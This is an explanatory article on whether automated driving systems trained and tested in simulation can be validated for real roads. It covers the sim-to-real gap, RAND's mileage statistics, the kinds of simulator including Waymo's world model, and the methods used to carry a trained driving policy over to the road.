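# Can driving systems trained in simulation be validated for the real road?

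## What does it mean to train and validate a driving system in simulation?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human driver. Robotaxis in several American cities use these systems. Developers do much of the training and testing in simulators, which are programs that calculate how a vehicle and the traffic around it would move and what the vehicle's sensors would register. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo said its system had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads with no human driver, and billions of miles in simulation.

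Every simulator only approximates real road surfaces, pedestrians and camera images, so software that drives well in simulation may drive differently on a street. Engineers call the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one the sim-to-real gap. To validate a system trained in simulation, a developer needs good grounds to believe that it will also drive well on real roads.

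### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles an hour down a city street, and a pedestrian is walking towards the road from behind a delivery van parked at the kerb. In the sensing step, the car's cameras record images, its lidar units time the return of laser pulses to measure distance, and its radar does something similar with radio waves. Perception turns these raw readings into objects, here a stationary van and a half-hidden person beside it moving at walking pace. Localization works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, which may be the kerb or the lane. Planning uses those possible futures to produce a path, such as slowing gently and drifting to the left. Control converts the path into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The cycle then repeats with new readings from the car's new position.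 At this speed the car covers about 18 feet in half a second, so if it detects the pedestrian half a second late, it has that much less distance in which to respond, even if every later step works perfectly.

A modular system uses a separate piece of software for each step. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites Autoware, an open driving stack, as an example. Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next, so when the car brakes late they can find out whether perception missed the pedestrian or planning gave her too little weight. Problems tend to arise where one module relies on another's output. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that a prediction module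 may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. A plain detection score can give as much weight to a parked car two streets away as to the pedestrian.

An end-to-end system replaces some or all of this chain with a learned policy, the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into a planned path or control command. Training adjusts the whole system to improve the final driving output. In the simplest form, such as NVIDIA's Dave-2, a neural network takes in camera images and outputs driving commands. Many current systems have more structure. Guan and colleagues define end-to-end driving by what the training optimizes, and include systems that build an internal picture of lanes, objects and free space. The boundary between modular and end-to-end systems is unclear. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* lists TransFuser, a well-known research system, as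 modular, while Guan and colleagues treat it as end-to-end.

A driving system's design affects what a simulator has to get right. An engineer can test a modular planner without simulating sensors by giving it a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which takes little computation to produce. A camera-to-steering network needs images, and any flaw in them may influence the driving. Guan and colleagues note that joint training also makes a failure harder to trace to its source. It can let a policy learn shortcuts too, such as relying on the car's current speed and largely ignoring the cameras.

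### Open loop and closed loop

The cheapest way to test such a system is to play it a recording. Suppose a human driver recorded a drive in which they passed that van and braked for the pedestrian. A tester feeds the recording to the software frame by frame and measures how far the software's proposed path lies from the path the human drove. This is called open-loop testing because the system's choices do not change what it receives next. If the software proposes to brake half a second late, its score gets slightly worse, but the next frame still shows the street from where the human's car was.

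In closed-loop testing, the system's actions move the vehicle and so change what it senses next. If the software brakes half a second late, the car stops about 18 feet further on, possibly past a pedestrian, and the software has to handle the situation it has created. According to Guan and colleagues, this matters a great deal for policies trained on human driving, because a small deviation takes the car into positions that the human drivers were seldom in. The training data has few examples of what to do there, so the errors compound.

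Open-loop scores can also mark down good driving. The recorded path is what one driver did on one occasion, and a system loses points for departing from it, even by waiting a moment longer or giving the van a wider berth. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, cites evidence that tests on fixed inputs and tests with feedback can find failures on different inputs.

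Some set-ups combine recorded traffic with simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end systems, makes the other road users follow paths recorded from real traffic, while the simulator generates what the tested car senses. The tested car can depart from what the original car did, but the other road users don't react to it. If it stops where the original car did not, a recorded vehicle behind it will keep moving along its recorded path.

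### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification is checking that a driving system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the system is fit for its real use. A system can pass verification and still be unfit for use. For example, a specification might require the car to brake for every pedestrian its sensors can pick out within a certain distance, and the car might do so in ten thousand test scenes, all with ordinarily dressed pedestrians. Waymo has generated a simulated scene with a person in a Tyrannosaurus costume. If the car fails to brake for that person, it is unfit for real roads, where people sometimes wear costumes, even though the verification was sound for the scenes it covered.

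Waymo makes roughly the same division in its own procedures. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes "scenario-based verification", which compares the software's behaviour with requirements in chosen situations, and "simulated deployments", which run the software through large volumes of driving to measure its overall performance. The simulated deployments come closer to validation because they draw on what the fleet met on the road and depend less on what an engineer thought to specify.

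Judging whether a system is fit for use requires stating the use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive, and a safety claim applies only within it. On its public safety data hub, for example, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets only, and notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow. That record therefore cannot support a claim about safety on snow-covered freeways.

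Developers gather all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, describes this approach without prescribing a testing method. The usual requirement is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) bases Waymo's safety case on this idea. European and United Nations rules also use it, with human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). In practice, developers make the judgement separately for each new deployment, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an assessment of the remaining risk.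 Waymo (2025) reviews twelve criteria before it approves a deployment, because it holds that no single metric or method can evaluate safety.

### Why road miles alone are not enough

The obvious alternative is to drive the cars on real roads and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculates how far the cars would have to drive.

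Let F be the chance of a fatality in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose a test fleet completes n miles with no deaths. If a system with fatality rate F would have managed that only 5% of the time, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes:

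required miles = −ln(0.05) / fatality rate ≈ 3 / fatality rate

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance without a death is about 275 million miles, because human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and a process that averages three events produces none about one time in twenty. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. That rate would lower the required distance to 272 million miles.

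This is a floor, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death along the way raises the figure to about 435 million miles, by the more general formula that Kalra and Paddock give in a footnote. Other questions cost far more:

| Claim about fatalities, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given zero deaths | 275 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
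| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion |
| The rate is 5% better than the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 215 billion |

The 95% confidence level is debatable. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, and at that level their formula gives a minimum of only 64 million miles. Developers can also measure something more common than deaths. For reported injuries, the minimum at 95% confidence drops to 3.9 million miles, and showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million, which is within reach of a large fleet. But neither change makes it practical to support a claim about deaths before release, when the developer has to decide. When Waymo published its methods in October 2020, it was already carrying passengers in cars with no driver. Its fleet had covered just over 20 million self-driving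 miles, about 7% of the minimum for deaths at 95% confidence, and only 74,000 of those had been driverless, so the decision to remove the driver must have rested largely on something other than mileage.

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles, just short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities. Reaching 275 million would not necessarily change that, because RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths and the comparison is with a national benchmark. Waymo instead compares itself with human drivers in its own cities, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

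Software updates create a further problem, which may be the worse one. The formula applies to a single system with a fixed F. When the developer changes the software, F may change too, and the miles already driven are evidence about the old version. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer released a new version every month, each one would be replaced after driving less than 1% of the required distance.

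Developers accept the principle. Webb, Smith and colleagues tie each readiness decision to a specific configuration and deployment. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) says that it updates its safety case before any safety-relevant software release, hardware change or revision of its operations. Waymo's published crash rates pool many releases, which the company defends on the grounds that the rates measure the effect its service has had on crashes so far. For the safety of the next release, it points to its safety case.

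Miles driven with an earlier version of the software can still count as evidence after an update, depending on what changed. If the update only changes the passengers' screen, the driving stays the same and the record carries over. Retraining a neural network, however, can shift parameters throughout the network, so a policy that now handles roundabouts better may handle parked vans worse. Any claim about how much of the old record still applies then needs its own evidence. The practical way to get it is to run both versions through the same scenes thousands of times, which nobody can do on a public road.

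### Three uses of simulation

Developers use simulators to train driving systems, find faults in them and supply evidence for the safety case. These three uses need different amounts of realism, though people often discuss it as if they all needed the same amount.

Training tolerates simulator errors better than other uses of simulation do. The policy practises in the simulator or learns from images the simulator produced, and if it learns something false, later tests may catch the mistake. A policy can still learn useful skills from a crude simulator.

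Fault-finding requires more of a simulator. Engineers search for scenes in which the system fails, including scenes too rare or dangerous to stage. The Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that Waymo announced in February 2026, produces camera and lidar data for a tornado, an elephant in the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can also use it to replay a real drive with a different decision, to see whether the car could safely have proceeded where it gave way. An unrealistic scene can cause what Lambertenghi and colleagues call a false alarm, a failure that would not occur in reality, which wastes engineers' time. But a fault they confirm is real whether or not the simulator reproduces how often such scenes occur.

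Safety evidence is the demanding use of simulation. When a developer writes in a safety case that the system avoided a collision in 99.9% of simulated conflicts, any error in the simulator affects that claim. The dangerous error is false confidence, in which the simulation is easier than the real road and hides failures that the real system would have. For example, simulated pedestrians might stand out more sharply than real ones do through a wet lens at dusk. Because developers don't investigate why a test passed, such an error may go unnoticed until the system is on a public road. The mix of simulated scenes also has to match real driving, because a failure rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs.

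So a simulator can be excellent for one purpose but unproven for another. Waymo's announcement makes a good case that its World Model can produce scenes worth testing. But it does not compare how the software responded to a simulated scene with how it responded to the same scene on a road, and supporting a safety claim would require that comparison.

### What "responds as designers expect" can mean

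Designers who say their system behaves as expected on the road could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

- **(a) Same scene, same behaviour.** The system does in a real scene what it did in the simulated copy of that scene.
- **(b) Same failure rate.** The system's real rate of failure matches the rate that the developer predicted.
- **(c) Acceptable behaviour in unmodelled conditions.** The system drives acceptably in situations that nobody put into the simulator.

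Suppose a simulator predicts 10 failures in 1,000 scenes, and a road test of the same scenes also produces 10, but in ten different scenes. The matching rates support claim (b), but the simulator was wrong about twenty scenes, with ten false alarms and ten missed failures, which undermines claim (a). The totals matched by chance and may not match for the next software release. Claim (a) can also hold while claim (b) fails. A car may behave identically in simulation and on the road in every scene the developer reproduced, yet the predicted failure rate may still be far too low because dangerous scenes are more common on the road than in the test set.

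Claim (c) is harder to test than the other two, because an unmodelled situation has no simulated version or predicted rate to compare with the real one. It also sets a different standard. The car must behave acceptably, whether or not anyone predicted what it would do. Slowing to a stop in front of an elephant would probably be acceptable. The RAND calculation applies directly to (b). A road record is also evidence about (c), but only through the unmodelled situations that occurred in those miles.

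## Where does a simulated drive differ from a real one?

A simulated drive can differ from a real one in the street, the traffic, the sensor readings or the car itself, and the most likely errors depend on how the simulator works. The four main kinds of simulator are game engines, log replay, neural reconstruction and world models. Developers often combine them, for instance by placing recorded traffic in a generated street.

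### Game engines

A game-engine simulator works much like a driving video game. Researchers most often use CARLA, an open-source example, which appears in 45 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped.

An engineer gives the simulator a 3D model of a town, a description of the car and its sensors, the weather, and rules for the other traffic. At each time step, the simulator uses equations of motion to calculate how the car responds to the latest steering and braking command, and moves the other road users according to their rules. It then draws the scene as the car's cameras would capture it. For lidar, it calculates which surface each laser pulse would hit and how far away that surface is. It outputs these sensor readings along with the exact position of every object, so a tester can easily check whether the car hit anything.

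A simulated street contains only what somebody modelled, so its typical errors are omissions and simplifications. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera frame with a similar simulated one and mark differences in the general look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the depiction of road users. They add that it takes a separate investigation to find out whether any of these differences affects how the car drives.

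Engineers can at least look for these errors one component at a time. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people built each component of such a simulator deliberately. An engineer can therefore compare a tyre model or a lidar model with physical measurements and measure the difference.

### Log replay

Log replay starts from a recording of a real drive, which in its simplest form lists where every road user was at each moment. The program puts the tested car where the recorded car was and moves it according to its own commands, while everyone else follows the recorded paths. The output is a set of positions, which the tester can check for collisions and near misses. If the driving software needs camera images, another kind of simulator has to produce them. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites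 the driving benchmark NAVSIM as an example of replay on real-world data and calls the result "closed-loop-like".

Recorded traffic is realistic until the tested car departs from what the original car did. Any rear-end collisions that follow show up as failures that somebody will look into, but a false pass is harder to notice. Suppose the human driver in the recording signalled and edged towards the next lane, and a van dropped back to make room. In the replay, the van drops back at the same moment whatever the tested car does. Software that changes lane without signalling gets a gap that a real van driver might have refused, and passes the test.

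Testers can reduce this problem by keeping replays short. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which tests planning software among recorded traffic, starts each simulation only 1.2 seconds before the event of interest, so the tested car has little time to depart from the original car's timing. Testers can also replace the recorded road users with models that react, as 29 of the mapped studies do in some form, but they then have to establish how realistic those models are.

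### Neural reconstruction

Neural reconstruction turns a recording into a 3D scene, from which a program can render what the cameras would capture wherever the tested car goes. It uses the camera footage, the position of each camera at each moment, and often lidar. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a common technique, the scene consists of a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. An optimization procedure adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and opacity until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. Older methods need separate tuning for every scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, instead uses a trained network to convert a 10- to 20-second multi-camera recording into separate layers for the static street, the moving objects and the sky in about 1.5 seconds.

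Close to the recorded path, the images can look very much like the originals. They get worse further away because the cameras never captured some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, and because blobs that look right from the recorded viewpoints may look wrong from others. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the simulator having to extrapolate beyond the recorded data.

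Even a small departure from the recorded path can cause trouble. *ConFixGS* (2026), a method for repairing flawed reconstructions, treats views 1 metre and 3 metres to the side of that path as outside the data. An American lane is typically about 3.7 metres wide, so one lane change takes the car past both distances. A hard swerve around a pedestrian, the sort of manoeuvre a tester wants to study, may do so too. *ConFixGS* reports stable images without noticeable artefacts at these offsets, but its evidence is visual inspection of examples.

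Reconstruction also depends on what the cameras recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that it works poorly for novel or highly dynamic scenes, though the paper presents a world model as the alternative. Oefinger and colleagues are less critical and consider reconstruction's errors largely a matter of appearance, which a tester can partly measure against the source recording.

### World models

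Google DeepMind (2025) defines world models as AI systems that can simulate aspects of the world, so that an agent can predict how its surroundings will change and how its actions will affect them. A driving world model generates the sensor data directly. XPeng, a carmaker, describes one in some detail in *X-World 1.6* (2026). Its inputs are the requested motion of the car, the other road users, the road geometry, the traffic lights and road markings, a text description of the conditions, and the geometry of seven cameras. Engineers can add evidence about a particular place, such as a laser scan or reference photographs. To generate the next stretch of video for all seven cameras, the model starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps, guided by these inputs and the video it has already generated. The driving software responds with a new path, and the cycle repeats.

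This procedure produces a plausible continuation, which may not be the correct one. Where *X-World 1.6* lacks evidence about a place, it fills in the rest from patterns learned in training. A blank wall might be generated as a row of shops, and a pedestrian who walks behind a van might never reappear. A world model can also fail to respond to its control signals. *CausalDrive* (2026) describes the danger that the tested car brakes but the generated street keeps approaching at the old speed.

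Oefinger and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, which contain many examples of gentle braking and very few of a car swerving hard towards the kerb. Their predictions are therefore least reliable for actions that people seldom take, and a policy under test may take those actions. The error is also hard to measure, because there is no real recording to compare with the future the model generated.

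Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better visual quality was worse at following commanded actions. Two models are a small sample, but the result rules out treating appearance as a reliable guide to how a model behaves. *WorldLens* (2025) tested a pretrained planner inside several world models. The planner did much worse in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones, and it completed very little of its routes in any of the models.

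*Beyond the Benchmark* reports more encouraging figures for a later system. When a recorded human path was driven inside its world model, it got through all 90 test events. When the planner received simulated images in place of the corresponding real ones, its planned position four seconds ahead moved by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the simulated images themselves have little effect on this planner. But the comparison needs real frames, so it is weaker evidence about what happens once the tested car has left the recorded path. The 1% of frames where the decisions differed would also matter a good deal if they came just before a collision.

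### The Waymo World Model

Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that turns a text prompt into an environment a user can move around in. Genie 3 runs in real time at 24 frames per second, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

Waymo says most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own road data, whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so the adapted model can generate scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data matching the company's own sensors, alongside the camera images.

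Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, which lets them replay a recorded drive along a different route. They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use words to request changes such as fog or a different time of day. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the Waymo car evades a wrong-way vehicle.

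The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality because the simulation derives from actual footage. That argument is fair for the camera images but weaker for the lidar data, because an ordinary camera does not measure distance and the model has to infer it.

Waymo also claims that its model stays realistic and consistent when a simulated route strays too far from the original for Gaussian splatting, whose reconstructions then break down visually. The published evidence for this is a selection of videos and interactive lidar views. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement also gives no figure for how often objects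 appear or vanish, how closely the lidar agrees with the cameras, or how long a simulation stays reliable. Waymo may well have measured all of this internally, but outsiders cannot check. The company does acknowledge that stable quality gets harder to maintain as a simulation runs longer, and it offers a more efficient version of the model for long scenes.

Google DeepMind released a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift over time. Waymo's adapted model may drift more or less than Genie does, but the problem evidently persists in the next generation of the underlying technology.

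Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of evidence that makes the missing information easier to specify:

| Level | What the developer has to show about the world model |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks coherent and stable |
| L1 | Different driving actions produce correspondingly different results |
| L2 | Its reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and it refuses inputs outside those conditions |
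| L3 | Testers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the driving policy |
| L4 | Good results in simulation go with good results in reality, within the declared conditions |

Waymo's demonstrations are relevant to L0 and L1 at most. The ladder is only a proposal, and its designers say they have not yet shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also say there are no general methods yet for the refusal that L2 requires.

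### Six places where a gap can enter

Most tests combine simulated and real parts. For example, a physical car can drive among virtual traffic, and a car's actual computer can process simulated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore divide a test into six components and classify each as simulated, real or something in between. The discrepancies below illustrate what can go wrong in each component.

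- **Scenario**, meaning the road and the conditions. The simulated street has crisp lane lines, while the real one has worn paint with the ghost of an older line beside it.
- **Actors**, meaning the other road users. Simulated pedestrians wait at the kerb for a gap, while a real one steps out looking at a phone.
- **Perception**, meaning the sensors and the readings they deliver. On a wet road the lorry ahead throws up spray, and real lidar pulses bounce back off the droplets. A simulator with no model of spray produces a clean view of the lorry.
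- **Localization**. A simulator can supply the car's exact position, but among tall buildings satellite signals reflect off the walls and a real estimate may be a metre out.
- **Actuation**, meaning steering, brakes, throttle and the motion of the vehicle. The simulated car slows the instant it receives the command, while real brakes need a moment to build up pressure.
- **Computing hardware**, which the study labels "ECU/control" and which includes the driving software it runs. A simulator can stop its clock while the software finishes a calculation. On a real street everyone keeps moving, so if a crowded junction takes longer to process, the command arrives late.

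A developer may have an excellent lidar model and still test among simulated pedestrians who behave unrealistically. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even six accurate components don't guarantee an accurate whole, because timing, correlated errors and feedback all affect how the components work together.

### How a small error grows

Feedback is the reason a discrepancy too small to notice in one frame can decide the outcome of a drive. Take a car in the middle of a straight lane when a gust of wind pushes it 20 centimetres to the right. Every half second, the software steers so as to remove 80% of the offset it has measured. But the measurement takes time to process, so each correction relies on an offset that is slightly out of date:

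new offset = current offset − 0.8 × (offset at the time of the measurement)

Suppose the simulator assumes that the measurement is one cycle old, while the computer in the real car needs two. Nothing else differs. The car swings from side to side in both cases, and the greatest offset in each swing is as follows:

| | Start | 2nd swing | 3rd swing | 4th swing | 5th swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
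| Simulator (one cycle late) | 20 cm | 15 cm | 11 cm | 8 cm | 5 cm |
| Real car (two cycles late) | 20 cm | 31 cm | 43 cm | 64 cm | 91 cm |

In the simulator, the wobble caused by the gust dies away. On the road, each correction arrives half a second late, after the car has already started to come back, so it pushes the car too far the other way. The next measured offset is larger, and so is the next correction. A car 2 metres wide has about 80 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane, so it crosses the line about ten seconds after the gust. The wobble grows even though the delay stays the same. An open-loop test would not have shown this growth, because late commands don't move the car in such a test. This example uses a slow correction cycle to keep the arithmetic short. Real controllers make corrections far more often, and their designers allow for delay.

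A world model adds a second source of growing error because the simulator also works from its own earlier output. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how the driving model bases its decisions on generated images, while the world model bases the next images on its own previous ones and on the path just chosen, so both move steadily away from anything in the recording. *HorizonDrive* (2026) also describes the world model's errors compounding with the planner's. If the simulated car ends up against the kerb after thirty seconds, the tester may not know whether the driving model or the world model caused it.

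FlowSim, a simulator by Wu and colleagues, can predict each future moment directly from a real recorded frame rather than through a series of generated ones, which avoids one kind of accumulated error. Instead of generating images, it predicts the internal representation that the driving network would have computed from them, taking 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. But because FlowSim learns to imitate the internals of one particular driving network, a developer who retrains the part of the network that processes images would probably have to retrain the simulator and check it again.

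### False confidence and false alarms

A difference between the simulated and real drive matters to a tester if it changes whether the system passes. It can produce false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, or a false alarm, where it fails in simulation but passes on the road.

The same flaw in a simulator can change the result of one test and not another. Suppose a simulator leaves out the tenth of a second that real brakes need to build up pressure. At 25 miles an hour, the real car travels about 1.1 metres further before it stops. If the simulated car stops 5 metres short of a stationary lorry, the real car also stops in time, but if the simulated car stops only 0.8 metres short, it passes the test and the real car hits the lorry.

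A cautious developer might require a margin of 1.5 metres in simulation. That rule catches the collision, but it also rejects a run in which the simulated car stops 1.3 metres short and the real car would have stopped with about 20 centimetres to spare. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that stricter criteria may be right when false confidence is the more serious error, but they want developers to report the extra false alarms. They also call for collections of paired tests, which run the same software in the same scenario in reality and in simulation. These collections would list all the agreements and disagreements, and treat cases near the pass mark separately from routine ones.

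Running a simulation more often is no substitute for a physical test. Repetition averages out the variation that some simulators show between runs, but it doesn't correct errors in the model, such as a missing brake delay. Using several simulators may help to find failures, but they can share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that a physical test would give the same result.

### What 235 studies have measured

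Researchers have put far more effort into narrowing these gaps than into finding out which of them matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues concluded this from a review of 235 publications. In May 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for work published since 2018 and found 4,195 publications. They removed those without verifiable peer review, which left 3,186, and three reviewers then excluded 2,899 as irrelevant and 52 as surveys.

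Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, while 56 only measure it. Nearly all report some kind of check, and 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. Fifteen of the studies that propose a remedy do not substantively evaluate whether it works.

Most of the checks cover only one part of the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the main measurements into four families, covering sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies use more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Just 37 test a complete driving system, from sensing to actuation. A study of lidar realism doesn't need to test the complete system, but without that test it cannot show whether better lidar simulation changes how a car drives.

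Localization gets the least attention of the six components. Perception is the sole focus of 84 studies and the scenario is the sole focus of 51, but no study takes localization as the main aspect of the gap, even jointly with another. Seven studies do investigate position estimation among other things, while the set-ups proposed in 105 studies leave localization out. Researchers may regard it as a solved problem, but the mapping gives no evidence on this. Localization still matters because a one-metre error in a car's estimated position may lead it to plan a path through the wrong part of the road, even if its planning is otherwise sound.

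The counts also do not measure how well any remedy works. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy may change how the car drives, which may then change the test verdict. Each link needs its own evidence. More realistic images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error may reverse a verdict when the car is close to its braking limit. Even the 61 studies with several families of measurement may not have traced this chain, and it is not possible to tell from the reviewers' extracted data how many did.

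The mapping's reviewers divided most of the screening among themselves, so many of the papers were judged by only one person. They measured their agreement on only ten pilot studies, where it was substantial. Their search also left out industrial reports and unpublished company work. Robotaxi operators hold most of the driverless road data, so outside researchers may never have read some of the best comparisons between simulated and real drives.

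## How does a system trained in simulation carry its skill to the road?

A policy trained in simulation has practised only on imperfect simulations of real streets. Developers have four main ways to make its skill carry over to real roads. They vary the simulator, make real inputs resemble simulated ones, add real data to the training, or build the practice scenes from recordings of real roads. Each method relies on an assumption about how simulation and reality differ.

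Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The policy drives in the simulator, and a formula called the reward adds points for things like progress and subtracts them for things like collisions. The training program then adjusts the policy to make the actions that earned more points more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but the policy learns whatever earns points in the simulator, even if it wouldn't be sensible on a street.

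### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, engineers randomly change the simulator's settings from one practice drive to the next. They might vary the light, the colour of the road surface, the grip of the tyres or the delay before a command takes effect. The policy has to work across the whole range. Engineers assume that the real road falls within that range, so that driving on it is like driving in one more variation of the simulator.

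In the earlier example of a car pushed sideways by a gust, steering that removed 80% of the measured offset worked with a delay of one cycle but not two. Training with delays of one, two and three cycles would have forced the policy to correct more gently. Removing 40% of the offset makes the wobble die away at all three delays, though the car takes slightly longer to first return to the middle of the lane. With a delay of two cycles, successive swings measure 20, 10 and 5 centimetres. But if the real computer takes four cycles, the swings grow from 20 to 26 to 32 centimetres.

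Randomisation also fails when it leaves out a variation that matters. Changing the colour of intact lane lines, for example, never produces a worn line with traces of an older one beside it. Randomising over too wide a range can make a policy overcautious. If it has trained on both ice and dry asphalt and can't tell which it is on, it may brake everywhere as if on ice. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) add in *Sim2Real-AD* that randomisation does not translate commands between vehicles. A real van may respond quite differently to a throttle setting that suits a simulated saloon car.

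### Making real and simulated inputs look alike

Domain adaptation is meant to remove the difference between simulated and real inputs. One method translates images between simulated and real styles, for instance by giving a simulated street the texture and lighting of a photograph. Another works on the network's internal features. A second network is trained to classify images as real or simulated from these features, and training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer distinguish them.

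Both methods assume that the two sets of images show much the same things and differ mainly in appearance. If only the real images contain spray from lorries, a network trained to remove this difference may discard information about spray that it needs. Huang and colleagues also object that these methods need a lot of real data and retraining for each new vehicle.

Their own alternative converts real inputs into the form the policy was trained on. The policy learned to drive in CARLA from a perfect overhead map of the road and everything on it, which no real car has. On the vehicle, a pretrained network labels the pixels of a single front camera image, and a geometric projection places the labeled pixels on the ground to make a rough copy of that map. The policy also outputs a desired curvature and speed, which each vehicle's controller turns into steering and throttle.

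In a comparison on 200 simulated frames, the rough map covered 79% of the road surface ahead, but only 42% of what it labelled as road was road. Its overlap with the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights was below 1%. In CARLA, the best of three policies completed 57% of its test routes with the perfect map, 37% after the change of commands, and 27% when the rough map also replaced the perfect one. The original policy completed 20% with the rough map and no adaptation, so the method recovered about a fifth of the loss. Of 30 runs with the full method, eight succeeded, nine ended in collisions and 13 in red-light violations.

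### Mixing real and simulated data

Adding real data is the simplest remedy. Developers assume that the real examples will correct for the simulator's errors, while the simulated ones supply situations that people seldom record, such as recovering from a bad position.

Published results show uneven gains from training in simulation. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds 237,000 simulated scenes to about 100,000 real ones when training a camera-based planner. This raises the planner's score on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recordings, from 51.5 to 57.1. All of the gain comes from the part of the test that starts the car in a displaced position, where the score rises by 8.3 points, while the score on the ordinary recorded positions falls by 1.8.

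Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that the same simulated collection, SimScale, raises the NAVSIM-v2 score of DrivoR, a planner that learned from human driving, from 48.3 to 54.7. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator made from reconstructed real scenes, DrivoR's driving score rises from 35.7 to 38.1, but it completes less of its routes. Rowe and colleagues point out that SimScale's designers selected paths that score well on NAVSIM-v2's own measure. Some of the larger gain on NAVSIM-v2 may therefore come from preparation for that test.

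Training on a mix of simulated and real images can also fail because the network learns to tell them apart. It may then learn to recover from a skid only in simulated images, since none of the real training images showed a skid.

### Practising in reconstructed scenes

The fourth approach trains the policy inside neural reconstructions of recorded drives, where the images are realistic and the policy's mistakes affect what happens next. This depends on the images and traffic staying believable after the car leaves the recorded path, which is where neural reconstruction and log replay are weakest.

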